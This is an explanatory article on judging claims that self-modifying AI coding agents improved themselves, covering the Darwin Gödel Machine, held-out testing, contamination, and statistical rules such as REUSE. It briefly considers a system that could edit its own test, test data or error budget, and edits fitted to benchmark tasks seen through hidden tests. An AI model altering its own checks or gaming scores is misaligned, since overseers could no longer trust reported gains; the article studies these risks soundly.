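# Evaluating claims that a self-modifying AI system has improved itself

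## What a claim of self-improvement asserts

A self-modifying AI system is a program that changes its own code, rules, prompts or weights and keeps running with the changes. Research on such programs ranges from Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which rewrote its own rules of thumb in the early 1980s, to current coding agents, which use a large language model to read, write and run software. A coding agent is itself software, so it can edit its own source code like any other code. Its developers usually let it keep the edits that raise its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded tasks. If the score has risen by the end, they report that the system has improved itself.

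A typical report runs like this: a coding agent edited its own code, and its benchmark score rose from 20% to 50%. Those are the figures that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave for their agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair jobs from real software projects. Anyone who calls this self-improvement is asserting four separate things:

- The score rose. The final version did better than the original on the tasks that the developers ran.
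- True performance rose. The final version would also do better, on average, over the whole range of tasks from which the benchmark is a sample.
- The system's own edits caused the rise, and not a newer language model, extra computation or help from the developers.
- The system also became better at making edits, so that its next round of changes should be better than the last.

The list gets steadily harder to establish, and each item can be true while the one after it is false.

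If an edit adds a hint about a software library that happens to appear in five of a benchmark's fifty tasks, the score may rise by ten points even though the hint is useless on other projects. A score can also rise by chance, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often edits that bring no real improvement are accepted by a loop that takes whichever of up to eight proposed edits scores best. Over 30 runs the loop accepted about 390 edits, and 75 of them brought no improvement on fresh examples. The final systems were still about seven percentage points better than the one they started from. The claim that the system improved was therefore true of these runs, even though not every accepted edit was an improvement.

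Suppose the developers switch to a newer language model halfway through a run, and the score and true performance both rise. The system's edits may have contributed nothing. A less obvious case is an edit that makes the agent try each task five times and submit its best attempt. The edit does raise performance, but the original agent might have done equally well if given five attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) addresses this by comparing self-edited agents with plain repeated sampling under the same budget.

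Finally, an agent might write itself a guide to the error messages of a popular web framework. This edit makes it better at repairing websites, but if the agent's own code does not use that framework, the guide will not help it make its next edit to itself. An agent's capacity for further self-improvement, which some researchers call metaproductivity, has to be judged by its later edits. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for a controlled comparison showing that the revised improver produces better subsequent updates than the unchanged one, with equal resources and a comparable starting state. A review of robotics research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), uses a four-level scale on which a system that has revised its learning process and passed the revision on reaches only the third level. The top level requires evidence that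 the revised process learns better.

### The modification loop

Nearly all of these systems run some version of one loop:

1. The current version of the system, or a separate program working on its behalf, proposes one or more candidates, meaning new versions that nobody has accepted yet. It usually works from a record of earlier attempts, such as failed tests and error messages.
2. The candidates attempt a set of tasks, and a scoring program marks the results.
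3. An acceptance rule decides. Promotion makes a candidate the new current version, and rejection leaves the old one in place.
4. The loop starts again from whichever version is now current.

If A(t) is the system after t rounds and C is the candidate, then A(t+1) = C after a promotion and A(t+1) = A(t) after a rejection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of many variants, keeps an archive of old versions and can branch from any of them. In all the variants, results from one round shape the proposals of the next.

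*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, counts a system as self-evolving only if it retains a change to itself, uses that change in later work and does better as a result than the earlier version did under comparable conditions. When an agent sees a test fail and corrects its patch, it changes its work but not necessarily itself, so a patch that then passes is not by itself evidence that the agent has improved.

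Systems differ in what the loop may change. In Eurisko it was rules. A modern agent has two main parts. The base model is the trained language model, and its weights are the numbers set by training. The harness is the code around the base model: the prompts, the tools the model can call, its memory and the logic that controls the order of work. Most research leaves the base model alone. Of the 108 methods in Zhou and colleagues' survey, only 14 mainly update weights. The other 94 edit the harness in the broad sense: 51 mainly change stored resources such as memory, skills and tools, and 43 mainly change how the work is organised. Harness edits are popular partly because people can read and undo them. A change to the weights can affect every later decision, and its effects are much harder to identify afterwards.

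### True performance

Such an experiment uses two sets of tasks. Scores on the search set decide which candidates survive. The held-out set has no influence on the search, and evaluators use it only to measure the result. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the system was a program for classifying land by forest type, the smaller search set had 2,000 examples, which the loop reused in each of 200 rounds, and the held-out set had 50,000. Because the winner is chosen for its score on the search set, that score tends to be too high.

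The quantity of real interest is the average over all the tasks that the claim is about. Sun and colleagues define the true performance of a system A as

V(A) = E[s(A, W)].

Here W is a task drawn at random from the whole range, s(A, W) is A's score on that task, between 0 and 1, and E is the average over these draws and any randomness in A's behavior. For pass-or-fail tasks, V(A) is the probability that A solves a random task. The true improvement from replacing A with a new version B is V(B) − V(A). A false promotion is one where this difference is zero or negative. The optimism gap is the improvement measured on the search set minus the true improvement. Nobody can observe V directly, but a held-out score is an estimate of it.

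Under this definition, "better" has no meaning until someone has fixed the range of tasks and the scoring rule. For example, an agent might solve 60% of tasks in each of two programming languages, Python and Rust, and after an edit solve 80% of the Python tasks and 30% of the Rust tasks. V rises from 60% to 75% if 90% of the agent's work is in Python and the rest in Rust, but falls to 45% if only 30% is in Python.

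Whether a system has improved also depends on the budget at which it is measured. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial repair problem small enough to examine completely. Two procedures searched 2,187 possible programs for the one that matched a given specification. The first tried the programs in a fixed order. The second followed the same order but skipped every program ruled out by a counterexample from an earlier failed check. Given enough time, both solved every task, but the first needed 1,094 checks on average, while the second needed 10.42 and never more than 35. A benchmark that allowed 35 checks per task would therefore have shown a rise from 1.6% to 100%, even though the first procedure could already solve every task with more checks. This is a large and real improvement in V at that budget, but it would be a mistake to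 call it a new ability.

Evaluators must also decide in advance what A and B refer to. Suppose a system lowers its own learning rate, a setting that controls how fast its weights change in training, and the network it then trains scores higher. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the claim that this trained network is better from the claim that this way of training is better. Testing the network on new examples supports the first claim. The second requires several fresh training runs under each setting, because a single run may have gone well by chance.

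### Three standards for accepting an edit

An acceptance rule sets a standard of evidence, and researchers have tried three: a proof, a lasting rise in reward, and a test on sample tasks.

The most demanding is a mathematical proof that the edit will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine on this principle and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine runs a program that deals with its tasks, and alongside it a program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for the future success the machine can expect. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs until it has proved this theorem about one of them:

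utility if the machine switches to the rewrite now > utility if it keeps its present code.

The machine then executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

A rewrite that satisfies the theorem is better than waiting for an alternative, because keeping the present code would mean continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal in this sense. Its utility also includes its effect on all later rewrites, so a single proof covers both task performance and the ability to make further edits.

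All of this requires a utility function that someone can write down and axioms that do not contradict each other. For the proof to hold outside the machine, the axioms must also be true. The machine must forgo every improvement that it cannot prove with the axioms, time and memory it has. Some proofs might be easy. In Schmidhuber's example, an edit doubles the speed of one of the machine's own subroutines, and the machine needs to prove only that switching is better, without calculating by how much. Typical edits to a coding agent are harder to prove beneficial. Zhang and colleagues mention a testing tool that works well in one setup and may confuse the agent in another, and they conclude that in practice nobody can prove most such changes beneficial. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to obtaining an adequate model of a complex learning system, and then a proof from it, rather than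 to uncertainty itself, since axioms can include probabilities. Better theorem provers would help with the proof, but someone would still have to write axioms that predict how a large neural network responds to a new tool.

Schmidhuber had worked earlier on a standard that needs no proofs. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, judged each edit by how quickly the system collected reward afterwards. The system has one life with no resets, and the clock keeps running while it learns and tests. Before an edit it saves the old settings. At later checkpoints it undoes edits, most recent first, until the survivors satisfy what the paper calls the success-story criterion. If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times from which the surviving edits date,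 the criterion is

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Reward per unit of time must be higher since each surviving edit than since the surviving edit before it. Suppose a system has collected 100 units of reward when it makes an edit at step 1,000, 200 units when it makes another at step 1,500, and 250 units by step 2,000. It has earned 0.125 per step over its whole life, 0.15 since the earlier edit and 0.10 since the later one. The later edit is removed because 0.10 is lower than 0.15, and the earlier edit stays because 0.15 is higher than the lifetime rate of 0.125.

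The rule has the advantage of crediting an edit for whatever it makes possible later, including better edits. It is also strict. In one experiment, the system learned to compute a series of increasingly difficult formulas and made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. But the rule guarantees only that reward sped up after each surviving edit. The system assumes the speed-up will last, based on a single experience, with no second copy running through the same period without the edit. If the tasks happened to get easier at step 1,000, an edit made then would be credited with the improvement. Schmidhuber and colleagues themselves decline to say that an algorithm has learned to learn if it improves "merely by luck". They also note that the criterion is of little use where reward falls whatever the system does, since no edit can then mark a real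 speed-up. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) still described the method as "waiting to be re-discovered".

Current systems mostly do something simpler. They run the candidate on a sample of tasks, compare its score with those of other versions, and keep it if it does well enough. This shows only that the score rose on those tasks. A statistical test can guarantee more. The procedure of Wu and colleagues keeps the probability that the system ever accepts an edit that brings no improvement below a level chosen in advance, such as 5% for the entire run. This requires that the range of tasks and the scoring rule stay fixed, and that the test remain valid even though earlier results influenced the choice of candidate. One way to keep the test valid is to draw fresh tasks after the candidate is final. The system must also be unable to edit the test,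 the test data or the record of how much of the error allowance it has used. The guarantee therefore applies only when the system can't modify these parts, whereas the Gödel machine may rewrite everything. Nor does the guarantee mean that the system will find any improvements, or that the ones it accepts are the best available.

The number of tasks needed to meet this standard rises steeply as the improvements get smaller. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks are enough for one simple test. With a 5% risk of a false promotion and an 80% chance of recognising a real gain, about 200 tasks are enough for a gain of 30 percentage points, the size of the jump from 20% to 50%. A gain of five points requires about 7,200. More sensitive tests may need fewer tasks, but many individual edits improve the score by less than five points.

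Developers settled on sample tests for practical reasons. The tests need no axioms, and they work on a system that nobody understands in detail. Software tasks come in separate units that a computer can reset and repeat, so the old and new versions can face identical tasks, which is impossible for a system that runs only once, without resets. Benchmarks for these tasks also already existed. But sample tests don't directly measure future self-modification. A proof in the Gödel machine covers every later self-modification, and the success-story criterion at least measures those that have happened so far, while a score on repair tasks measures the repair of other people's software. Zhang and colleagues bridge that gap with what they call a key assumption, that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding ability and that an agent that codes better will also be better at modifying itself.

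## When a higher benchmark score means a better system

Whether a higher score reflects greater skill depends largely on which tasks produced it. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agents on several sets of tasks and with several base models, and the results differ widely.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. It has a base model and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views and edits files. The editing tool can only show or overwrite a whole file, so the agent has to rewrite the entire file to change one line. The search changes only the harness and leaves the base model frozen. In the main experiment, the base model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers filtered to remove unsolvable tasks.

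An archive holds every working agent found so far. Each round adds to it as follows:

1. The search draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents with high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
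4. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

An agent that scores worse than its parent can therefore have children of its own. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two such setbacks. Scores matter when the search chooses parents. If α is the share of tasks that an agent solves and n is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

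1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves 50% of its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves 20%, so the search picks the stronger agent about ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the search is about equally likely to pick either agent.

Testing is expensive, at about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, so weak candidates get short tests. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that show they can edit code attempt another 50. If an agent solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, testing stopped at the 50-task stage. Each run produced one new agent per round for 80 rounds. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents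 could rewrite their own code but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

The SWE-bench run produced the rise from 20% to 50% mentioned earlier. On the full Polyglot benchmark, where o3-mini was the base model during testing, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. (On the 50 tasks that guided the Polyglot search, the final score was 38.0%.)

The edits behind these gains look like ordinary software engineering. The best SWE-bench agent could view a chosen range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also checked its patches and started again if one was empty or changed only test files, making at most three attempts. The best Polyglot agent also made up to three attempts, used test results from each to guide the next, and submitted the best. Other edits helped agents handle conversations too long for the base model, or had a second model choose between several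 solutions. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by human developers, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same base model, so the search had roughly matched good manual work.

### What the transfer tests add

The 50.0% score comes from the same 200 tasks that the search used to compare its best candidates. The score therefore doesn't show whether the edits help with software repair in general or just suit these tasks.

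The second kind was possible here. The model that requested new features read the hidden tests for the failed task, along with their results, so a request could have included an answer. The prompt asked for features that would be useful in any project, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of hard-coded solutions when they checked the logs and edits by hand, so plain copying is unlikely. A subtler fit, such as a tool that happens to suit the way one project organises its code, is harder to spot. About three quarters of the 200 tasks come from the web framework Django, and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy. The full SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from twelve projects.

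The more the test tasks differ from those used in the search, the broader the claim of improvement they can support. New tasks from the same benchmark show whether the edits help beyond the tasks used in the search, but the projects, format and grading stay the same. A different benchmark changes the format and often the programming language. A different kind of work, such as analysing experimental data or drafting a contract, would show whether the agent is better at anything besides programming tasks with automatic tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding results include tests on a different benchmark but not on a different kind of work.

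Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the base model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The gain evidently does not depend on one model, but these results leave open whether it extends to new tasks. The tests used 200 tasks, and the only set of 200 that the paper describes is the one used in the search. An edit that suited those Django tasks would probably help any model that attempted them.

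Merely changing the model removed most of the gain on Polyglot. The gain was 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used for scoring during the search, but only 1.3 points (32.0% to 33.3%) and 1.2 points (35.6% to 36.8%) with two other models. Both of these models scored higher in the original agent than o3-mini did in the final one. Perhaps the edits mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the other models did not share.

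The most informative test applied the agent from the SWE-bench run to Polyglot, which had not been used to develop it. The agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, against 14.2% for the original agent with o3-mini. This 14.7-point gain is nearly as large as the one from running the search on Polyglot directly. If both agents used o3-mini, the edits helped with a new base model as well as a new benchmark. This result is hard to explain as overfitting to 200 Python repair tasks.

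The evidence that gains transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench is weak. The agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. If the test used 200 tasks, that is 49 solved instead of 40. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives the difference a standard error of about four points, so it could easily be due to chance. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution from scratch in one file, while SWE-bench tasks may need changes across several files of an existing project, so practice on the simpler format may not prepare an agent for SWE-bench. The change of base model may also matter, since the Polyglot edits had added little with models other than o3-mini.

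In a further run, the search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as an agent whose search had covered all of them, and far better than the original agent. This is close to a held-out test within one benchmark, but Polyglot includes the same exercise in several languages, so a task in an unseen language may be a problem the search had already used in Python. For example, an exercise called Wordy appears in Python, Java, JavaScript and Rust among the 60 tasks of the main Polyglot run.

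### Held-out tasks from the same benchmark

A cleaner design splits the benchmark before the search begins. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for the search and kept the other 450 for measurement. Their system, HarnessCompass, started from a harness with a single shell tool and a short prompt, and its base model was GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

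In each round, HarnessCompass builds two new versions of the harness, one that changes only executable parts, such as tools, and one that changes only written guidance, such as prompts and memory. The version that scores higher on the 50 tasks becomes the basis for the next harness if it also beats the current one, and a merging step adds any compatible edits from the other version. To keep out task-specific content, edits may not name a task, a test or a function from the software under repair, or include code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. The system also asks the agent where the harness hindered it, and discards any reported problem that the log of the attempt does not support.

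After five rounds, HarnessCompass had raised the search score from 54.0% to 66.0% and the held-out score from 51.6% to 60.4%. An earlier method, AHE, started from the same harness and base model and reached 63.0% on the search tasks after 20 rounds, but only 54.7% on the held-out tasks. The search gain minus the held-out gain estimates the optimism gap, which is 3.2 points for HarnessCompass and 5.9 for AHE. These estimates are rough because each search task is worth two points. But HarnessCompass's held-out gain of 8.8 points means it solved about 40 more of the 450 held-out tasks, which is substantial evidence that the harness is better at tasks of this type.

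Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Version | Search score (50 tasks) | Held-out score (450 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the rule against task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's feedback as well | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With separate versions and merging as well | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Adding the feedback raised the search score by 4 points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6. Someone who saw only the search scores would have counted this as progress. The last two versions have identical search scores but differ by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks.

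The same experiment helps with the question that the Darwin Gödel Machine's model swaps left open. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran the finished harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search. The score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on the other 450. The gain was more than twice as large on the search tasks. That ratio is uncertain with only 50 search tasks, but we would expect a larger gain on them if some edits suit particular tasks whichever model carries them out. Part of the gain from 19.0% to 59.5% may have the same cause.

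The mix of projects also affects the size of a gain. With GPT-5.4, HarnessCompass raised the score on Sphinx tasks from 35.2% to 58.0% and on Django tasks from 59.3% to 70.1%, while the score on scikit-learn tasks stayed close to its initial 73.4%. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks came from Django and Sphinx. If its edits also helped those two projects more than others, its gain on the full SWE-bench Verified would be smaller than 30 points.

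### A search that never sees task scores

A search cannot fit its edits to test results it never receives. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this basis, ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate). In each round, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. ELITE builds each one in a separate copy of the current agent. The model then compares the working copies, decides which ideas fit together and writes them into one new agent. Without using any benchmark tasks, ELITE replaces the parent with this new agent if it passes basic checks, such as whether the program runs and calls its tools correctly.

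Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that do use scores: the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well. All three started from the same agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model. The two score-based systems searched on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a 2025 benchmark of longer software tasks. Ren and colleagues then ran every final agent on those 60 tasks and on samples from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. In the table below, the scores for the three main systems are averages over three runs. The last two rows come from single runs of ELITE variants that kept one of the seven copies instead of combining them.

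| Agent | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Variant: keep the copy with the best Pro score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Variant: keep the copy that a model prefers | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |

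The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks used in its search and nothing on the other two benchmarks. Much of that gain may be a real improvement at tasks like those in Pro, rather than a fit to those 60 tasks, because ELITE gained 25.6 points on the same tasks without receiving any results from them. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, six of the seven copies from the first successful round already scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. The starting agent apparently had some handicap on Pro that many different edits could remove. Testing on Pro tasks outside the 60 would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include any.

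The variants give more direct evidence that selecting on scores can encourage a narrow fit. Keeping the copy with the best Pro score produced the highest Pro result in the table, but a Polyglot score seven points below ELITE's. Hiding the scores is not enough by itself. The variant that relied on a model's preferences also had no access to task scores, and it ended 18 points below the starting agent on Polyglot. The basic checks were also essential. Without them, ELITE averaged 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, all below the starting scores.

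ELITE's gains on the other two benchmarks have held up with different base models and a different starting agent. With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the base model, the Verified score rose from 48.0% to 56.7% and the Polyglot score from 50.0% to 61.3%. Ren and colleagues also applied the method to mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as its model. Verified rose from 70.0% to 78.0% and Polyglot from 72.0% to 78.0%. The samples seem to be small, because scores from individual runs on both benchmarks differ in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 tasks each. A gain of eight points would then be four tasks. Repeated runs on the same tasks show that the result is stable, but they do not make the tasks more representative. The agreement across three base models is stronger evidence than any one of these figures.

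It is less clear why the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits carried over to Polyglot in the original experiment but not here. The later run used a different base model and different search tasks, and its starting agent was much stronger, scoring 64.0% on its Polyglot sample compared with 14.2% on the full benchmark in the original. A stronger model may cope well enough with a crude editing tool that a better tool hardly helps. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with Qwen-3.7-Plus, which started at 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine again gained nothing on Polyglot, although it gained six points on Verified. The transfer results come from particular combinations of base model and search tasks, so it would be unwise to treat them as a fixed property of the method.

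### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench tasks come from open-source projects, so the bug reports and repairs are public. A language model may have been trained on both, which is called contamination. Zhang and colleagues think SWE-bench is probably in the training data of current models. They consider Polyglot a safer choice because fewer people use it.

Holding tasks out of the harness search does not protect against the base model having already seen them in training. The 450 held-out tasks in the HarnessCompass experiment were not used in the search, but they are just as public as the other 50 and may have appeared in GPT-5.4's training data to the same extent.

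With a frozen base model, contamination affects the scores both before and after the edits, so it doesn't create a gain by itself, but it can inflate one. Suppose the base model has memorized the published repairs for 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, but the original agent's unreliable editing tool corrupts half of them. A better tool lets the agent submit all 20 correctly, and the score rises by ten points. The tool is a real improvement, but on unfamiliar tasks it helps only when the model can work out a repair, so the gain there may be much smaller. Contamination is a greater risk in comparisons between base models, because a newer model may have been trained on more of the benchmark.

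The tests that grade the tasks can also be wrong. A test might reject a correct repair because it requires the exact wording of an error message that the task description never mentions, or it might check so little that it accepts a wrong repair. If the tests for ten tasks in a hundred reject every repair that follows from the description, an agent that works only from the description can't score above 90%. If contamination lets a model remember the published repairs, it can score higher by reproducing the unstated details. Near the top of the scale, a few extra points may therefore reflect memory instead of skill. Human reviewers filtered SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to remove tasks that agents could not solve, but this filtering doesn't address memorised repairs.

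Researchers were still using SWE-bench Verified in the second half of 2026, though its role had begun to change. In August, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used it for both the search and the final measurement. In November, Ren and colleagues ran their score-based searches on SWE-bench Pro and used Verified to check transfer. Pro may soon have little room left for higher scores. The three Huxley-Gödel Machine runs solved between 86.7% and 90.0% of the 60 Pro tasks, leaving at most eight unsolved. Switching benchmarks also reduces contamination only temporarily if the new tasks are public. Tasks written after the base model's training cutoff avoid this problem, and they are easier to collect if the base model is frozen, because the cutoff then stays the same throughout the search.

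## Errors from choosing the best of many versions

A benchmark can have representative tasks and correct tests and still overstate a system's progress, because of how the search chooses among versions. Sun and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this produces false promotions:

- Selection within a round. When several candidates compete, the winner is likely to be one whose score luck has raised.
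- Repeated testing. Each test has some chance of passing a useless candidate, and over many rounds at least one such error becomes likely.
- Adaptive reuse. The search designs later candidates in the light of earlier scores on the same tasks, so the candidates come to fit those tasks in particular.

### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each with a 40% chance of solving any task, and scores each agent on 50 tasks. If all the results are independent, the standard error of one agent's score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. An agent picked in advance would score 40% on average. The highest of the 80 scores would average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, or near 57%. A developer who compared that score with the starting agent's true rate of 40% would report a gain of 17 points, even though the winner is no better than the starting agent.

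The real bias is usually smaller because the agents all attempt the same tasks. Suppose every agent solves the same 15 of the 50 tasks, no agent solves another 25, and each has an even chance on each of the remaining ten. The average is still 40%, but luck now affects only ten tasks, and the best of the 80 agents scores about 47%. If the 50 tasks are easier than the benchmark as a whole, they raise the starting agent's score too, so much of the error cancels when we subtract that score from the best agent's. Real differences in ability also reduce the bias, because the agent with the top score is then more likely to be the most capable one.

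The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, with 80 agents and 50 search tasks, resembles this example. The final agent scored 38.0% on those tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored almost the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). The gain was therefore 24.0 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark, an optimism gap of about 7.5 points.

A single drop of this size is weak evidence of selection bias. An agent that could solve 30.7% of tasks in general, and had not been selected for its score, would still solve at least 19 of 50 random tasks (38%) about one time in six. Selection bias would cause a drop, but so would edits that suited those 50 tasks. Running the final agent on the 50 tasks several more times would help separate the explanations. A fall to about 31% would suggest that the original run was lucky, while a steady 38% would mean that these tasks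 suit this agent. Repeating the complete search several times would show whether the drop recurs.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are noisy, and they ran the full benchmark to get a more accurate estimate. The full-benchmark score is the better one to quote, though it may still be slightly too high because the benchmark includes the 50 tasks used in the search.

### Why the usual corrections fail on reused tasks

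The Bonferroni correction accounts for selection and repeated testing by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For example, a run that tests eight candidates in each of 200 rounds has 1,600 tests. Requiring each candidate to pass at a significance level of 0.05/1,600, about 0.00003, keeps the chance of any false promotion during the run below 5%.

This guarantee requires each test to be valid, which normally means that the test tasks were not used to design the candidate. Using fresh tasks in every round would meet this condition, but a loop that reuses its tasks usually violates it from the second round on.

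Suppose a search tries 100 edits that leave true performance unchanged but alter a few results at random. About 16 of them will, by luck, score at least one standard error above the current version. The search then combines those 16 edits into one candidate. If their effects on the score are independent and add up, the combined surplus is at least 16 of the original standard errors, while the standard error has grown only fourfold (√16). The new candidate is at least four standard errors ahead, so an ordinary test would give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the candidate is no better) of about 0.00003 or less. This is well below the Bonferroni threshold for 101 tests, about 0.0005, so the candidate passes even though its true performance is unchanged.

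Recording which edits seemed to work and combining them is a sensible and legitimate way to search. The correction fails because it counts only the 101 tests that took place. With different luck, the search would have combined a different set of edits, and there are a great many possible sets.

### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) so that a search can keep using one fixed set of tasks. With a probability of at least 95%, every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

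The first is a paired sign test. The candidate and the current version attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores every task that both solve or both fail. Each remaining task counts as a win if only the candidate solves it and a loss if only the current version does. A candidate that is no better wins each of these tasks with probability at most one half. If it wins n₊ of M such tasks, the p-value is therefore the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. For 12 wins and 4 losses, the p-value is 0.038, which would pass a single test at the 5% level.

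The second part restricts feedback to the program that proposes candidates. The program receives notice of which candidate, if any, was promoted, but no scores or results for individual tasks from the evaluation set. It can use separate development tasks without restriction.

With the development data and random choices fixed, each sequence of promotion decisions leads to one particular set of next candidates. In principle, someone could therefore list every candidate that might arise, as a branching tree, before looking at the evaluation set. Each comparison in the tree would then be an ordinary valid test. The guarantee holds whichever path the actual run follows if the error probabilities of all the comparisons in the tree add up to no more than 5%.

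The third part is the budget that divides up this 5%. In round t, after p earlier promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives

δ = α × 1/[t(t+1)] × 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] ÷ [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)].

α is the total permitted error, 0.05. The two fractions spread it over rounds and promotion counts so that the total never exceeds α, however long the run. C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the winners. The remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current round.

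In the first round with eight candidates, δ is about 0.0016. REUSE uses half of this for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain, so the threshold for promotion is about 0.0008. The candidate with 12 wins and 4 losses fails because it would need at least 15 wins on the 16 tasks where the two versions differed. By the tenth round, after two promotions, there are 2,304 possible histories and the threshold is about one in a billion. If the two versions differed on 100 tasks, the candidate would need to win 80 of them.

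Candidates cannot meet such thresholds on small benchmarks. If two agents differ on ten of 50 tasks, even ten wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.00098, which is too high to pass the first round. Sun and colleagues also derive an approximate value for the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect. For two versions that differ on a fifth of all tasks, it is about 7.6 points in the first round with 500 tasks and 3.8 points with 2,000, and it rises as the run continues. Some increase seems unavoidable, because Sun and colleagues prove that a search can defeat thresholds that rise too slowly, for a broad class of rules that promote a candidate when its test statistic passes a threshold. In their proof, the search collects lucky edits and combines them, which works even when the search receives only the promotion decisions.

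The restriction on feedback would also require changes to existing systems. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine would have to take the task logs that guide its edits from separate development tasks. The evaluation set must also be independent of the starting system, so it must be free of contamination.

### How much the false promotions mattered

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the forest-classification experiment described earlier. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to the classifier's type, input columns or settings. The table shows four of the promotion rules they compared, each run 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. The PACE-style rule gives every candidate its own test at the 5% level.

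| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True gain (points) | Optimism gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

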